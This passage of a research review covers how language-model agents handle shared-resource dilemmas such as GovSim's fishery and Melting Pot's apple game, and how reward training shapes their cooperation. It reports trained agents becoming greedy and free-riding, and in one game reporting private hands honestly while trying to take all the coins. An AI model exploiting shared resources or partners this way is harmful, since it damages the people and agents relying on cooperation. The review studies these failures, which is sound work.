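These findings are compatible if agents can fail for different reasons. Thinking further ahead helps an agent that doesn't realise the lake will be empty next month, but an agent that already understands the game may use the same ability to work out that it gains 1 ton and loses 0.4 by overfishing, or that it can leave punishment to others. GovSim's weaker models mostly failed to foresee the collapse, so their results can't show how stronger models would handle the incentive to free-ride.

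Understanding a game doesn't guarantee coordination either. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of overuse by groups of language-model agents, cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

An experiment could separate understanding from incentives by telling every agent the sustainable harvest and varying the number of agents on the lake. In a full lake, taking an extra ton reduces the overfisher's own later catch by 1 ton with two agents, 0.4 with five and 0.2 with ten. If stronger reasoners responded more sharply than weaker ones to the number of agents, better reasoning would be making them more sensitive to the temptation to overfish.

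### Training language models on reward

Reinforcement learning can change a language model's network, so the changes in its behaviour last beyond a single run. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several models this way in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three two-player dilemmas, none of which involved a resource stock. The agents play many games, and training then makes the choices from games with above-average rewards more likely.

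When each agent learned from its own reward, every model family became greedy in all three games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models initially earned more than two constant defectors would, but training lowered their rewards. In a coin-division game, each agent got a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the coins were worth ten times as much to the agent with the winning hand. Each agent could send a message before proposing a split. The trained agents reported their hands honestly, then tried to take all the coins anyway.

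Training on the sum of both agents' rewards fixed the problem only when both agents cooperated. In the coin game, agents trained this way earned 49.9 per round with each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs, but against a greedy partner they earned 17.5 while the partner got 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which had done well among strangers on Melting Pot's open commons, earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy partners, who got 30.0. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents.

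In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) had language models play Melting Pot's apple game itself. Seven agents share six patches for 400 steps. The models were too small to steer an agent square by square, and even after training they collected no apples that way. Mao and Perrault therefore had them choose from a menu of short tasks, such as walking to a place or eating an apple in view, which ordinary code then carried out.

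With the menu but no training, the agents collected about 77 apples per episode and had killed all six patches by roughly step 200. With training, they collected about 98 and kept around 2.5 patches alive to the end. About two agents harvested while the rest waited.

That is a kind of restraint, since nobody was tagging the agents that waited. But every agent learned from the team's total harvest, so an agent lost no reward by letting another eat. The experiment removed the conflict of interest that makes a commons difficult, and the agents still lost more than half the patches. The test would be much harder if each agent learned only from the apples it ate. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that much of the restraint would then disappear.

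In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) also rewarded agents collectively, but tested them in a commons they had not been trained on. They trained a much larger model to work as a team of up to nine agents on 147 kinds of task, and at intervals during training they tested saved copies of it in a shared fishery. The agents requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed.

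The instructions stated the quota, so the agents only had to follow it. Small excesses can also do serious damage without causing a collapse. In GovSim, agents that always took 6% more than the sustainable amount would cut a full stock to about half in 12 months. The fishers could report one another to an authority but never did, perhaps because there was nothing serious to report or because they would not have reported violations anyway. Adding one agent that took twice its quota would help distinguish these explanations.

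The same model behaved less reliably in games without a stated quota. When agents could contribute to a public good without any punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of what they had at training step 100 to 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half. With punishment available, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In a Stag Hunt, the share of agents cooperating fell from 98% to 56% over training, while their reasoning grew from about 700 words to 1,100. Their reasoning expressed more concern that the others would not cooperate, but did not mention self-interest more often.

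### Changing the story and the company

If agents have learned how a resource works, its name shouldn't matter. Piatti and colleagues' models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, although the underlying numbers were the same. This could be because the models were familiar with overfishing, or because the other stories add a step in which an agent has to convert sheep into grass or production into pollution. A story about an invented resource with a single quantity would remove both the familiar setting and the extra step.

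Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs to discourage their agents from recalling a known solution. But they kept the fishing-village setting and gave the agents beliefs about sustainability and greed, so an agent could still recognise the kind of scenario it was in.

Piche and colleagues disguised their Prisoner's Dilemma more thoroughly by removing its name and calling the two choices A and B. The untrained models still earned more than agents that always defected, but agents choosing at random would have too, so this doesn't prove that the models recognised a reason to cooperate. In a more informative test, the researchers prompted an untrained model to reciprocate. It played something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where that strategy is famous, but did not cooperate robustly in the two less familiar games.

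The name of an action can also make an agent look public-spirited. In Cleanup, agents have to clear the river before apples can grow. Mao and Perrault's untrained agents chose the action labelled "fire clean" 95.8% of the time, but they fired in whatever direction they were facing, even with no dirt in view, and collected no apples. Mao and Perrault think the model picked the action because its name suggested cleaning.

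*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds each GovSim team from a single model so that no agent can dominate by being more capable. This is a sensible control, but agents running on the same model may agree because they share the same tendencies. A convention would be more convincing if it also formed between models that differ on what counts as a fair catch.

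The most direct test of a norm in GovSim added a fifth agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months. The newcomer was instructed to maximise its own profit and was given no information about the earlier months. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The average harvest fell more clearly, from 66 to 35 units per agent, and harvests became less equal. Melting Pot's cooperative agents had also lost much of their harvest to greedy strangers, but unlike the GovSim agents, they could not tell the strangers what they were doing wrong.

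In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, discussed it with the residents and then cut back to about what they were taking. Newcomers to a real fishery learn its rules in a similar way, though these residents could persuade the newcomer only by talking. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage in the other runs came from the newcomer's selfishness and how much from its ignorance of the agreement. Adding a newcomer with the same instructions as the residents would separate these two causes. Keeping that newcomer while replacing the original four agents would then show whether it passed the rule on to the new ones.
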